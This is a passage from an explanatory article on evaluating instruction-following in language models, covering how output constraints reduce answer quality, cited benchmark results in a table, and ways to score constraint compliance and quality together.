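The models could therefore write much longer answers while avoiding commas, or at least trying to, but they rarely did when the question included the ban. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues think instruction tuning ties good answers to a few familiar templates, which a ban disrupts. The comparison with base models supports this, although base models' scores also had less room to fall, since their unconstrained answers scored about 6 out of 10, compared with 8 to 9 for the instruction-tuned versions. If this explanation is right, a model can give a poor answer under a constraint even if nobody has rewarded it for passing a verifier.

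Shorter answers aren't always worse, so the researchers also checked content. GPT-4o listed the factual claims in a sample of unconstrained answers and found only 49.8% of them in the constrained ones. This probably overstates the loss, because a second unconstrained answer to the same question would also leave out some of the claims in the first.

Tasks with a known right answer can be scored without judging quality. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) took problems that a model had already solved and turned features of its correct answer, such as length, method and keywords, into five constraints. The model then tried the problem again with those constraints. The constraints can't make the problem unsolvable, because the first answer already met them (a manual check of 200 constraints confirmed this for 97.5%).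 The table gives the share of problems that a model solved again.

| Model | Mathematics | Multi-step questions | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 85.0% | 92.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 94.8% | 77.4% | 90.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.3% | 83.6% | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.9% | 78.9% | 61.2% |
| GLM-Z1 32B | 89.9% | 66.5% | 38.2% |

Some of these failures would have happened without the constraints, because some of the first solutions were lucky and a model would miss some of those problems on any second attempt. Qi and colleagues tested this on six models by making the mathematics problems longer without adding constraints. The models solved 94.6% of these again on average, compared with 89.4% of the problems with constraints. About half of the apparent loss in mathematics is therefore unrelated to the constraints, but luck could hardly explain a score of 38.2% on code.

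### Ways to score both

Reporting average constraint satisfaction and average quality is not enough, because the averages don't show whether the responses that meet the constraint are also good answers. Suppose two models each meet the constraint in half of their responses and have an average quality of 5.5. The first model's responses score 9 when they meet the constraint and 2 when they don't, and the reverse is true for the second. Half of the first model's responses are good answers that meet the constraint, but none of the second's are.

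Joint scoring separates the two models by counting a response only if it passes both checks. *RealControlBench* scores steering this way. The evaluator has to set the threshold for passing, and a response that barely passes counts as much as an excellent one.

Comparing the response with the model's unconstrained answer shows how much the constraint lowered quality. It can also reveal losses that a judge overlooks when reading one response at a time. For Llama 3.1 8B, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues measured a drop of 3.5% when the judge scored answers separately and 23.4% when it saw them in pairs. The larger figure isn't necessarily more accurate, because a decent short answer can look worse beside a long one than it would to a user who sees only the short one. The method also fails when the constraint is supposed to change the content, as with a 20-word summary, which should leave out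 most of what an unconstrained answer includes.

Content criteria avoid that problem because the evaluator can write them with the constraint in mind. The list of musical forms at the start of this section would have failed the criterion "defines all four terms", and it is fair to expect even a 20-word answer to meet the criterion "names the main cause". LIFT's items on required content are criteria of this kind. However, someone has to write criteria for every request, and the scores then depend on the judge.

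For constraints on form, it would be fairer to compare a model's answer with a good answer that also meets the constraint than with an unconstrained one. An evaluator could often produce such a reference by having a model answer freely and then rewrite its answer to meet the constraint, and using a verifier to check the result. If no rewrite passes without ruining the answer, the prompt is a poor test of whether a model can meet the constraint and still answer the request.
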